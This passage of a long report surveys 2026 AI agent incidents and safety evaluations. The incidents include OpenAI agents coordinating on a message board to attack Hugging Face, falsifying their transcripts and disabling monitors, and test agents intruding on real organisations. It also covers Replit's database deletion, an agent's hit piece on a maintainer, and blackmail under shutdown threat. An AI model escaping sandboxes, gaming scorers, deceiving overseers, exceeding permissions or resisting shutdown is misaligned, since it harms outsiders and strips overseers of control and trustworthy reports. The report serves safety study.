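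Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's creators thought 30 to 40 percent of the target programs might be impossible to exploit in the intended way. Researchers also knew that impossible tasks encourage cheating, which is the principle behind ImpossibleBench. So before it started, OpenAI could have picked out the tasks most likely to cause trouble. But it could not have been sure which were impossible, because a hard test should contain some tasks that nobody has solved yet.

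Agents were also more likely to join the message board when OpenAI let them reason for longer, and it let some of them reason for far longer than its customers can. OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents. The combination may have been unexpected, but it was hardly bad luck, because OpenAI had chosen the tasks and trained the model to persist.

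### What surprised an investigator

Cotra joined the investigation knowing that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. She still turned out to be wrong about five things.

She had expected a few agents that had escaped separately, or perhaps one that had started several helpers. In fact about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had used the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

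The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. She had read that they were "leaving notes", but thought this might be a garbled reference to the summaries that agents write for themselves.

Her third mistake was to assume that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their tasks. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had already found a way to work out the answer to any task. They believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got the answer, so they went looking for information about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

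She was also surprised by how much the agents helped one another. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would be useful to the others. Agents with little budget left came under pressure to volunteer.

Finally, agents had tampered with the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined. The trials seemed to be small, and the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the scorer rather than people.

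The general kind of failure was familiar to Cotra. Six months earlier, a typical public example of reward hacking was a single agent that edited a test so that its program would pass. She had not imagined hundreds of agents organising research into cheating. Since an expert who already knew the outcome could be this wrong about what led to it, it is hard to believe that anyone could have described those events in June. However, Cotra was working from OpenAI's public statements, while OpenAI's responders had seen the message board itself.

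The investigators and OpenAI still disagree somewhat about the motive. OpenAI describes attempts to look up solutions online as a main cause of the incident, although it also says many agents kept going because of what they believed about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues think learning about the scorer mattered more than finding answers.

The attack also depended on how agents influenced one another. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. A few refused. One reasoned that it should not harm real systems without authorisation, then went ahead after another agent posted the word "GO". Testers who examine one agent at a time would not see this influence.

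The investigation had other serious limits besides the loss of the main model and the reliance on another OpenAI model to read the transcripts. The three investigators spent only six days at the company. They accepted no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what the report notes. They also admit that a worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their edits.

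The limit that matters most for judging foresight is the period they covered. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside their remit, and they did not check its account of the signs in May or of the decision on 27 June. Most of what the public knows about those warnings comes from OpenAI, which missed them.

### The UK AI Security Institute

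On 25 July, four days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in, agents in a British government test also began to target outsiders. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two simulated networks that it uses to measure hacking ability. It ran seven models a total of 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

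Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. It tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and it did not expect them to use it against people. It had considered the risk acceptable with earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities grew. It also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. AISI, whose job is to find out what such models can do, describes the behaviour as reaching "an extent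 and severity we did not anticipate".

The news that OpenAI's agents had broken out of a sandbox was useful mainly as a warning that an agent with a hard task may treat anything it can reach as part of the task. It was easy to misread as a warning to check the sandbox. At AISI, that check would have found nothing wrong, because the sandbox held and the agents did not try to leave it.

A mistake in some of the prompts made the task look impossible to solve within the rules. This may have made agents more likely to break the rules, but it cannot explain why they broke them in runs they could have finished as intended.

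### Anthropic's review of its own tests

Anthropic began searching its records two days after OpenAI's announcement. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found three intrusions into real organisations' systems in 141,006 test runs. The intrusions involved six runs, the earliest in April.

All three incidents happened in tests built by an outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic believed the tests had no internet connection and told its models so, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

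In one test, the made-up target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of its data. In all four, the model wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it did not stop. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. It had written early on that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", and then decided that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

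OpenAI's staff had misjudged alarms, whereas Anthropic had no alarms at all. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could initially reach had not noticed anything either. Anthropic accepts that it and Irregular could have checked the connections beforehand and reviewed the records more thoroughly.

In August, Anthropic discovered a fourth intrusion, which an earlier deliberate search had missed. It was carried out in January 2026 by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, the agent had accidentally made its task impossible and tried to abort, but a fault in the test software prevented this, and it went on to attack an outsider's machine. If someone had read that transcript at the time, Anthropic would have had an example of the summer's pattern six months before the Hugging Face attack. After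 discovering the case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. In its later assessment, Anthropic said it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. It replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the setting was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames recklessness and a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue.

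Anthropic had seen milder forms of both before. In a simulated business, for example, Claude Fable 5 had found excuses for fixing prices, a practice it had earlier called unethical. Anthropic therefore says that the intrusions were a more severe form of a known kind of misalignment. But it admits that its pre-release testing "did not anticipate them". It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real.

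### What OpenAI disclosed later

The Hugging Face attack turned out to be the worst of many incidents. On 4 September, outside researchers published evidence that OpenAI agents had also been using a German programming wiki as a message board. According to 80,000 Hours, the agents made roughly 17,000 edits in May and June.

Fortune (2026) reported that the agents stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI had looked at the wiki. The researchers inferred that OpenAI staff had found out about the agents and shut them down. The timing makes that inference reasonable, but it does not show who at OpenAI knew or how widely the news spread.

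According to the technology news site SiliconANGLE, OpenAI saw the wiki activity as another example of misalignment it had already documented, and so did not treat it like the break-in at Hugging Face. Expecting a kind of failure can evidently make people less alarmed when it happens. The 17,000 edits to an obscure website were a sign that agents in supposedly restricted runs could reach the outside world and coordinate there, but they might have looked familiar to anyone who already knew that agents cheat and leave notes.

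Fortune (2026) later described other sites where agents had been active before and after the period covered by the first report. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI confirmed on 11 September that its agents had attacked the software service RubyGems two months before they attacked Hugging Face, but said that they had carried out only "benign tasks" on RubyGems.

Two weeks later OpenAI said that it had contacted dozens of organisations. Financial Express' *OpenAI pauses AI model training second time in 3 months* lists the agents' actions, which included getting round access controls, using exposed login details and posting spam. In at least 53 cases, an agent had uploaded a ChatGPT user's image to an outside website. The users had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data, but had not agreed to these uploads.

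Reuters reported in *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) that OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations by early October. The review covered about 50 petabytes of data, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026), and OpenAI still considered Hugging Face the most severe case.

Outsiders found some of the incidents quickly. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) describes an inquiry that the security company Asymmetric Security said it had begun only days earlier. The company examined activity from March to September and found that OpenAI agents had taken data from 55 websites. Most of the data was public, but the agents had also tried to create accounts and find files that the sites had exposed by mistake.

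These cases make it harder to describe the July behaviour as an outlier, because agents had been going beyond their tasks for months, on many sites, usually with minor consequences. The Hugging Face attack remains exceptionally severe among the cases OpenAI has identified.

### What had become predictable by October

OpenAI had foreseen this kind of failure well before July. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reported that the company had described a system for monitoring its own coding agents in March. The system looked for behaviour that went against a user's intentions or the company's security rules, but it did not cover the hacking tests.

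After the August reports, outsiders could also predict one form that incidents might take. Agents that have an impossible task and a route to the outside world may start probing other people's systems. In an October 2026 experiment by Trajectory Labs, Gemini agents with an impossible task probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Google makes the Gemini models, so the pattern was not limited to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But one experiment with an impossible task does not show how often agents would do the same during ordinary work.

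Knowing the pattern is also not enough to predict how often the next model will follow it. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time. A forecast for the newer models based on the older model's rate would have been far too high.

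Other failures in October did not fit the pattern. ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two OpenAI agents doing fairly routine software work. One applied an old instruction about not sending messages far more broadly than it should have, and so switched off automatic alerts to the security team. The other removed a program's connection to a monitor, then falsely told the user that it had not. OpenAI said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation". A company that had learned to watch for impossible tasks might not have been ready for either case.

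The scale of the incidents was harder to predict than their form, because it depended partly on accidents. The agents had set up another message board about five hours before the one behind the Hugging Face attack, but it attracted far less use. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the coordinators of the attack that the investigators had identified. Wijk and colleagues do not know why. The attack might have involved only a handful of agents if the second board had attracted as little use as the first, and it might have been worse if the coordinators had kept running.

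The best clue to the date was in OpenAI's training records. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks and shared more data with one another. OpenAI measured these trends only after the attack. If it had plotted them in June, it would have seen the problem getting worse, but it could not have predicted from them that agents would reach Hugging Face on 11 July.

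In September a model in training reached the live internet again. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a person was investigating within 18 minutes. OpenAI probably had no better idea of when this escape would happen than it had with the last one, but by then it expected something similar and had someone on call.

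## What has gone wrong in everyday use

Most of the incidents described so far began in tests or training runs, where developers had set very hard tasks and sometimes switched off safeguards. AI systems have also caused trouble with the more ordinary tasks that customers and employees usually give them, such as tidying an inbox or building a working website. This often happened after a test or trial had gone well.

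### Tests that missed the problem

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

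The update had passed the company's review. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update scored well on standard tests and that the few users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its written rules for models discouraged it, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the good results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

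The trial with users could hardly have caught the problem, because it relied on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The update had also begun to reward the model partly for such ratings during training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

OpenAI mentioned mental health and emotional dependence among its concerns but gave no figure for people harmed. People were using GPT-4o as a chatbot, so any harm depended on what they did after reading its answers.

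Testing an agent on the right task can also give misleading results. Summer Yue, the Meta safety director in Krueger's example of a "rogue" agent, first tried the agent on a small practice inbox, where it worked well. It ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets people set up personal AI agents. Her real inbox was so big that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation to make room, a step called compaction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the condensed record left out her original instruction to only suggest deletions. The agent then deleted more than 200 emails.

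In Voudouris and colleagues' terms, the size of the inbox was a feature of the situation that Yue had not varied. Few people would guess that the amount of email affects whether an agent retains its instructions.

### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business network SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent made by Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent deleted the live database anyway. It also told him he could not restore the data, but he recovered it manually, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin thought the agent had either made up this claim or not known about the recovery options.

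Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible", in a post that NDTV quoted. That weekend the company began automatically separating test databases from live ones. It is unclear whether Replit had ever tested how its agent behaved during a code freeze. The case supports the engineering view, because the separation works regardless of why an agent tries to delete data, and Replit could start introducing it within days.

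### An attack on a software maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a popular free library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun offered a small improvement to the code, and Shambaugh turned it down. Willison (2026) recounts that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written that accused Shambaugh of prejudice. The post was about 1,100 words long and drew on research into Shambaugh personally.

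The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh examined the operator's account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on his blog, The Shamblog. The operator described a "social experiment" in which the agent would find and fix bugs in scientific software with very little supervision. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

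The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down when it was right. The file contained no instruction to attack anyone, and Shambaugh was struck by how tame it was. The agent could edit the file, so it may have written some of those lines itself.

Shambaugh, the victim in this well-known case, estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a human wrote it while pretending to be an AI. His evidence includes 59 hours of continuous activity and a style unlike the operator's, but he has no logs beyond the agent's public actions.

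It is also hard to say which developer should have tested for this. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no one company could see everything the agent did. A company testing its own model would not have tested that combination of models, personality file and inattentive operator.

### Failures inside AI companies

In March 2026 an engineer at Meta used an internal agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on a company forum. The agent posted an answer there without permission, and another employee followed its advice. Employees without the right clearance could then access sensitive company and user data for nearly two hours, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating, but found no evidence that anyone had misused the data.

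A Meta spokesperson told The Guardian (2026) that a human could also have given bad advice. This is a reasonable point, because the data was exposed when a person followed the agent's advice. The advice would still have been wrong if the agent had asked permission to post it. Testing whether the agent posts without asking would therefore have revealed a real fault, but not the bad advice that led to the exposure.

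OpenAI has reported that employees using a new model, trained to work alone for very long periods, noticed kinds of failure that its existing tests had not covered. In one case, they told the model to post its results only on Slack, the chat service the company uses. But the public project it was working on called for results on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so the model spent an hour getting past the restrictions and posted them there. Earlier models had given up at that point.

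The harm in that case was slight, and other entrants in the public contest used the model's method to set new records. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company suspended access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring before letting a limited group use the model again. The company found the problem only after internal use had begun, but before customers had access.

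Some alarming reports concern systems that were not in use. On 18 November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised address. Schock (2026) notes in *OpenAI-Agent baute Skripte für heimliche Mail-Blindkopie* that this happened in training, the agent never ran the scripts and no customer was affected. The agent's task was to write a document about health and fitness, and it departed from that task after a compaction, as Yue's agent had. OpenAI found eight similar cases in the same training run. It suspects the cause was material meant to teach models to resist malicious instructions, but models trained without that material have done similar things.

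### Rebuilding reported incidents

News reports rarely prove what caused an incident, and they cannot show whether today's models would repeat it. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) tried to find out by rebuilding incidents as experiments. The Texas A&M University team used AI agents to collect 253 reports and check them against the most detailed sources available. They corrected 76 reports and found that two contradicted their sources. One headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

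For each chosen incident, AI agents built two offline versions of the situation. One contains the hazard reported as the cause, and the other, the matched control, is meant to be identical except that it lacks the hazard. In the Replit rebuild, a user asks the agent to fix a broken search function, and an agent would naturally run the software's automatic tests to check its repair. In the hazardous version, running those tests wipes 1,206 records because they use the live database, whereas the control's tests use a temporary one.

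The effect of the hazard on a model *M* is the difference between two probabilities:

*τ*(*M*) = P(harm | hazard present) − P(harm | hazard removed)

An ordinary program checks whether harm occurred by inspecting the files, records and messages at the end of each session. The researchers did not rely on the agents' own accounts, which were sometimes misleading. Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

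They tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and ran each model three times in every version. The models caused harm in 18 to 33 percent of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1 percent of control sessions, which lacked it. In the Replit rebuild, the models wiped the records about half the time. Another rebuild was based on an OpenAI agent's access to Australian government health portals, which led to an official investigation in September 2026. In that rebuild, the models used a saved login to enter a restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions with the hazard and in none of the control sessions.

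In the best-known result, Wang and colleagues reproduced the reported harm in 96 of 108 rebuilds, or 89 percent. The five models reproduced the harm in 57 of these in the main runs. The other 39 came only after the team tried other models, allowed more steps or filled in missing details, and 23 of those needed an older or weaker model.

One harmful session was also enough for a rebuild to count. If a model's true rate of harm were only 5 percent, at least one of 15 sessions would still go wrong with a probability of

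1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 54%

Thirty-two of the 108 rebuilds met a stricter standard, showing a statistically significant difference from their controls. So the harm described in most reports is possible, but in many cases current models rarely or never repeat it.

A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12 percent of hazardous sessions on the 63 rebuilds where the team could test it, compared with 15 to 35 percent for the five earlier models on the same rebuilds. The comparison is incomplete because Anthropic's safety filter blocked another 30 rebuilds.

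The team also ran ten recreated incidents, all involving destructive actions, in two commercial products, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, with approval prompts switched off. Only one incident recurred, but it happened every time. When a Mac moves files to Apple's cloud storage, it can leave empty placeholders behind. The agents copied the placeholders as if they were the files, then deleted the originals. In the recreated Replit incident, both products asked for permission first. The same models did about equally well on these ten cases in the researchers' own setup, so the low rate probably reflects the choice of cases more than any protection in the products.

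The experimenters put a hazard in the agent's way every time, so these percentages measure how often agents cause harm when they meet a hazard, not how often they cause harm in use.

### Why repeating the rule was not enough

Of the incidents that Wang and colleagues considered suitable for rebuilding, 72 had caused harm outside a demonstration or closed test, 62 of them without an attacker. Data loss was the most common harm. In 23 cases the agent acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong database, folder or recipient. In 21 it had what they call "unchecked authority", meaning it took a drastic step that would have been limited or needed someone's confirmation in a human workplace.

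To find out what might have prevented the harm, the researchers changed one thing at a time in the rebuilds that each model failed most often. The ranges cover the five models.

| Change | Sessions with harm |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| Add an irrelevant note after each result the agent's tools return | 83–98% |
| Repeat the rule in the user's message | 67–80% |
| Add a note stating the hazard | 58–82% |
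| Add a note stating the hazard and its consequence | 1 in 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, up to 62% for the others |
| Make a safe method available | 67–100% |
| Name the safe method in the task | 17–60% |

Repeating the rule did little because the agents mostly did not recognise how it applied. An agent may have been told not to touch the live database, yet run a test without recognising that the test will wipe it. This may be why Lemkin's repeated instructions did not help. A warning that the test will wipe the live database shows the agent how the rule applies, but whoever writes the warning must already know about the danger and could often remove it instead.

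The researchers also went back to the first harmful step in 208 sessions and had the same model choose again, changing one detail at a time. In 118 sessions, at least one change cut the harm by half or more. Usually the task had asked for the harmful step or the agent had never seen the hazard. In another 42 sessions, the model saw the hazard and went ahead even with a warning right before the step. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounted for 37 of those.

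Differences between rebuilds explained 75 percent of the variation in harm, while differences between models explained only 2 percent. This supports the engineers' emphasis on access and surroundings, at least for models as similar as these five. Asking a simulated user to confirm risky actions eliminated the harm, but with this safeguard one OpenAI model finished only 7 of 27 tasks, compared with 94 of 234 with no safeguard.

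The study has weaknesses. AI models did much of the building and labelling, and when a different model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the first versions, the two versions gave the same result for only six. Seven of the rebuilds that reproduced harm had imperfect controls, so something else may have caused some of the difference in those cases.

### Why incident counts do not give a rate

Several organisations count AI incidents, but they count different things. Manifold Security, which sells AI security, found 59 public reports of agents taking harmful actions their operators did not intend, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists only cases where an agent knowingly acted against its user's wishes. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* includes demonstrations by researchers but marks them separately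 from cases where someone suffered real harm. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, recorded 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, the Hindustan Times reported.

| Who counted | Number | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| METR | 44 | Deliberate overreach or deception, including 18 cases from METR's own tests |
| Manifold Security | 59 | Unintended harmful actions between July 2025 and September 2026 |
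| Wang and colleagues | 199 | Incidents suitable for rebuilding, of which 89 were attacks demonstrated by researchers |
| Enkrypt AI | 487 | Agent incidents of all kinds |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | About 340 in 30 days | Reported loss-of-control incidents |

Manifold's figure works out at about four incidents a month, so the British one is more than 80 times higher. Differences in definitions and search methods must account for most of the gap, because the agents in one list cannot have been 80 times as dangerous as those in the other.

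A consistent definition would still not be enough. The number of public reports *R* depends on three quantities:

*R* = *N* × *r* × *q*

Here *N* is the number of tasks that agents carry out, *r* is the share that end in harm and *q* is the share of harmful cases that become public. Suppose that agents carry out ten billion tasks and the public hears of 100 incidents. This could happen if one task in a million causes harm and one harmful case in a hundred becomes public. It could also happen if one task in ten thousand causes harm and one harmful case in ten thousand becomes public. There would be a hundred times as many harmful cases in the second scenario as in the first.

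This also makes trends hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues found 13 suitable incidents that involved no attacker in 2025 and 77 in the first ten months of 2026, about a sevenfold rise in the monthly rate. Agents may have become more dangerous, but people also gave them more work, and journalists had more reason to look for such stories after July.

Which incidents become public depends heavily on which companies choose to publish them. Of the 24 cases that METR took from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it issues with new models. A company that published nothing would have no incidents on such a list, even if some had occurred. METR also says it cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies failed to notice or report.

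Even companies that disclose incidents often take months to do so. In Manifold's list, which ran to 30 October, the median delay was 70 days from the first harmful action. If that delay is typical, more than half of the incidents that began after 21 August had not yet been made public, so counts for the latest months are always too low. Only 24 percent of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and only 12 percent gave the exact model and version, which makes it hard for anyone else to check whether a fault is still present.

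Summaries can also leave out important facts. The OECD incident monitor's entry on the Meta incident, *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), has an AI-written summary that attributes the exposure to a "rogue AI agent" and omits the employee who carried out the advice. Someone counting incidents from that summary could easily record this one as an agent seizing access rather than giving bad advice.

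Surveys avoid some of these problems by asking organisations directly. Kiteworks' *AI Agent Incidents* cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Token Security in which 65 percent of organisations said agents had caused at least one security incident in the past year. If that is roughly right, most incidents never reach a public list. But Token Security and Kiteworks both sell security products, and the figure may mix trivial incidents with serious ones.

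To estimate how often incidents happen, someone has to record the uneventful sessions too. OpenAI did this with the system it described in March for monitoring its own coding agents. IT Brief UK reported that the system covered tens of millions of sessions over five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them set off by deliberate tests. It raised no alerts at the highest level of severity. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, the system raised at most about one moderate alert per 20,000 sessions.

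That is a real rate, but only of alerts for one company's staff doing one kind of work. The monitor caught every problem that employees had reported separately, which is encouraging, but both may have missed the best-hidden cases. The rate also does not measure how often a customer's agent deletes the wrong emails.

### Mistakes and determined pursuit

By Shah and colleagues' definition, an agent that unknowingly deletes the wrong folder has made a mistake, whereas the model that spent an hour getting its results onto GitHub knew about the restriction and worked around it. Most of the publicly reported harm resembles the first case. Wang and colleagues counted 72 cases of harm outside demonstrations and closed tests, and blamed only ten on "goal overreach", in which an agent leaves its assigned scope, tampers with a test or escapes a sandbox.

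At least four of those ten cases must have started in AI companies' own test environments, not in ordinary work, before harming outsiders, as the Hugging Face attack did. Of the 27 cases of goal overreach among the 199 incidents, 21 came from such environments and only six from anywhere else.

One reason for the difference may be that everyday tasks are usually possible. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the first stage of the Hugging Face incident with 70 agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. They made the task impossible for 35 of the agents by giving each one's decryption key to another agent. One line in the settings mentioned a message board, and 11 of the 35 agents without a key used it to ask for help. When that line mentioned a read-only site instead, none of the 70 agents posted on the board. In another run, the researchers told agents not to message one another,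 but 39 of 50 agents without a key still did.

Asking for a missing key is much less serious than attacking another company, and the experiment could not reproduce the escape that followed. But its results suggest that small, widely available models will break a rule when they are stuck. Customers' agents also get stuck when a password has expired or a file has moved.

METR believes that most of the 24 cases it took from public documents happened in real use, so knowing overreach is not confined to tests. Of all 44 cases it collected, 25 showed signs of both overreach and deception, and in five the agent had taken steps that might have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent in the collection had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, although the OpenAI coding agents that switched off alerts in October later came close to disabling one.

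Mistakes may also dominate the public record partly because they are easier to notice. Lemkin could see that his database was gone. If an agent bypasses a restriction and delivers what a customer asked for, she sees only the finished job and has no reason to report anything unless she reads the logs.

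## Whether behaviour in tests shows behaviour in use

Somebody reads the logs in a test, unlike in most everyday use. But a test can mislead the tester about how the model will behave in use, because the conditions may differ or the model may recognise the test and change its behaviour. Either problem can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is in use.

### The same model in a different set-up

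To measure the most a model can do, developers often run it without the safeguards that customers' models have, as OpenAI did in July 2026. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model compromises the surrounding infrastructure while working on ExploitGym's hacking tasks. OpenAI found that this tendency "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with ChatGPT's scaffolding and standing instructions.

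If the production set-up cuts the rate of attacks on infrastructure a hundredfold, a model that attacks in half of its test runs without that set-up would do so in one run in 200 in a product. Such a test can therefore make a model look much worse than it is in use. OpenAI's technical report gives the ratio but not the underlying rates, and it says only that the drop can be this large, so it may sometimes be smaller.

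The finding is reassuring about ChatGPT but not about OpenAI's own network. The agents were in the test set-up when they attacked Hugging Face, so the higher propensity was the relevant one. Agents' behaviour in a test can affect real systems if they can get out of the sandbox.

There is also no standard adjustment for converting a test result into an estimate of behaviour in use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in simulated workplaces with deliberately ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. OpenAI ran the models with and without its "confirmation policy", the default instructions for when a customer's agent should stop and ask for approval.

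| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, without policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy cut the older model's overall rate by more than half but made little difference to Astra's, which was much lower to begin with. Expecting Astra's rate to halve in use as well would have been too optimistic.

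The wording of a task can matter as much as a safeguard. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet use more explicitly. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) add that OpenAI's cyber safeguards, which were off during the tests, would probably have blocked much of the behaviour.

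In all these comparisons, the barer test gave a worse result or about the same one. Tests that are shorter or tidier than real work give better results than real use does. Summer Yue's agent, for example, behaved well on a small practice inbox but then deleted her real emails.

### The blackmail experiments

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, reports the best-known tests of misconduct by AI agents. Researchers put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at invented companies. In the main scenario, the model read messages revealing that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. The messages gave the model both a motive and the means for blackmail, though nobody suggested it.

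Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs. The rate was 80 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Anthropic said it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

Critics called the scenario contrived, and Summerfield and colleagues pointed out that its designers had ruled out milder options. The 96 percent rate measures how a model responds to that particular set of emails. It doesn't estimate how often an office assistant will blackmail anyone, because few inboxes contain both a plan to shut the assistant down and a damaging secret about the person behind that plan.

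But strange conditions also arise by accident. OpenAI accidentally gave its agents an impossible spreadsheet task in May 2026, and AISI wrote prompts that unintentionally made a task look unsolvable within the rules. A contrived test can show which conditions are dangerous before someone creates them by mistake.

Another objection is that models misbehave in such tests to please the researchers. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained to be more sycophantic also became better at detecting signs of an evaluation. It also describes experiments with activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the signals inside a network while it runs. In GPT-OSS-20b, an open OpenAI model, patterns linked to sycophancy raised evaluation awareness about as much as patterns linked to scheming.

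In one version of the experiment, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it concluded that it was in a test. One would expect the reverse if models blackmailed because they thought the test called for it. At least for that model, recognising the test seems to have made the results look better.

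Later tests of this general kind found less extreme behaviour. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models in simulated settings, with some safeguards turned off. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's half of the tests, which covered self-preservation among other tendencies, in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. They saw some concerning behaviour from every model but judged none egregiously misaligned.

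A year later, Apollo Research gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, in which it could falsify the labels on data. According to the system card, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the prompt explained that inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs.

On those figures, the older model was about 200 times as likely to cheat. But Apollo Research declined to treat Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction. It had only three days to test Astra, whose reasoning often included remarks that it might be in a test.

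### How often models recognise a test

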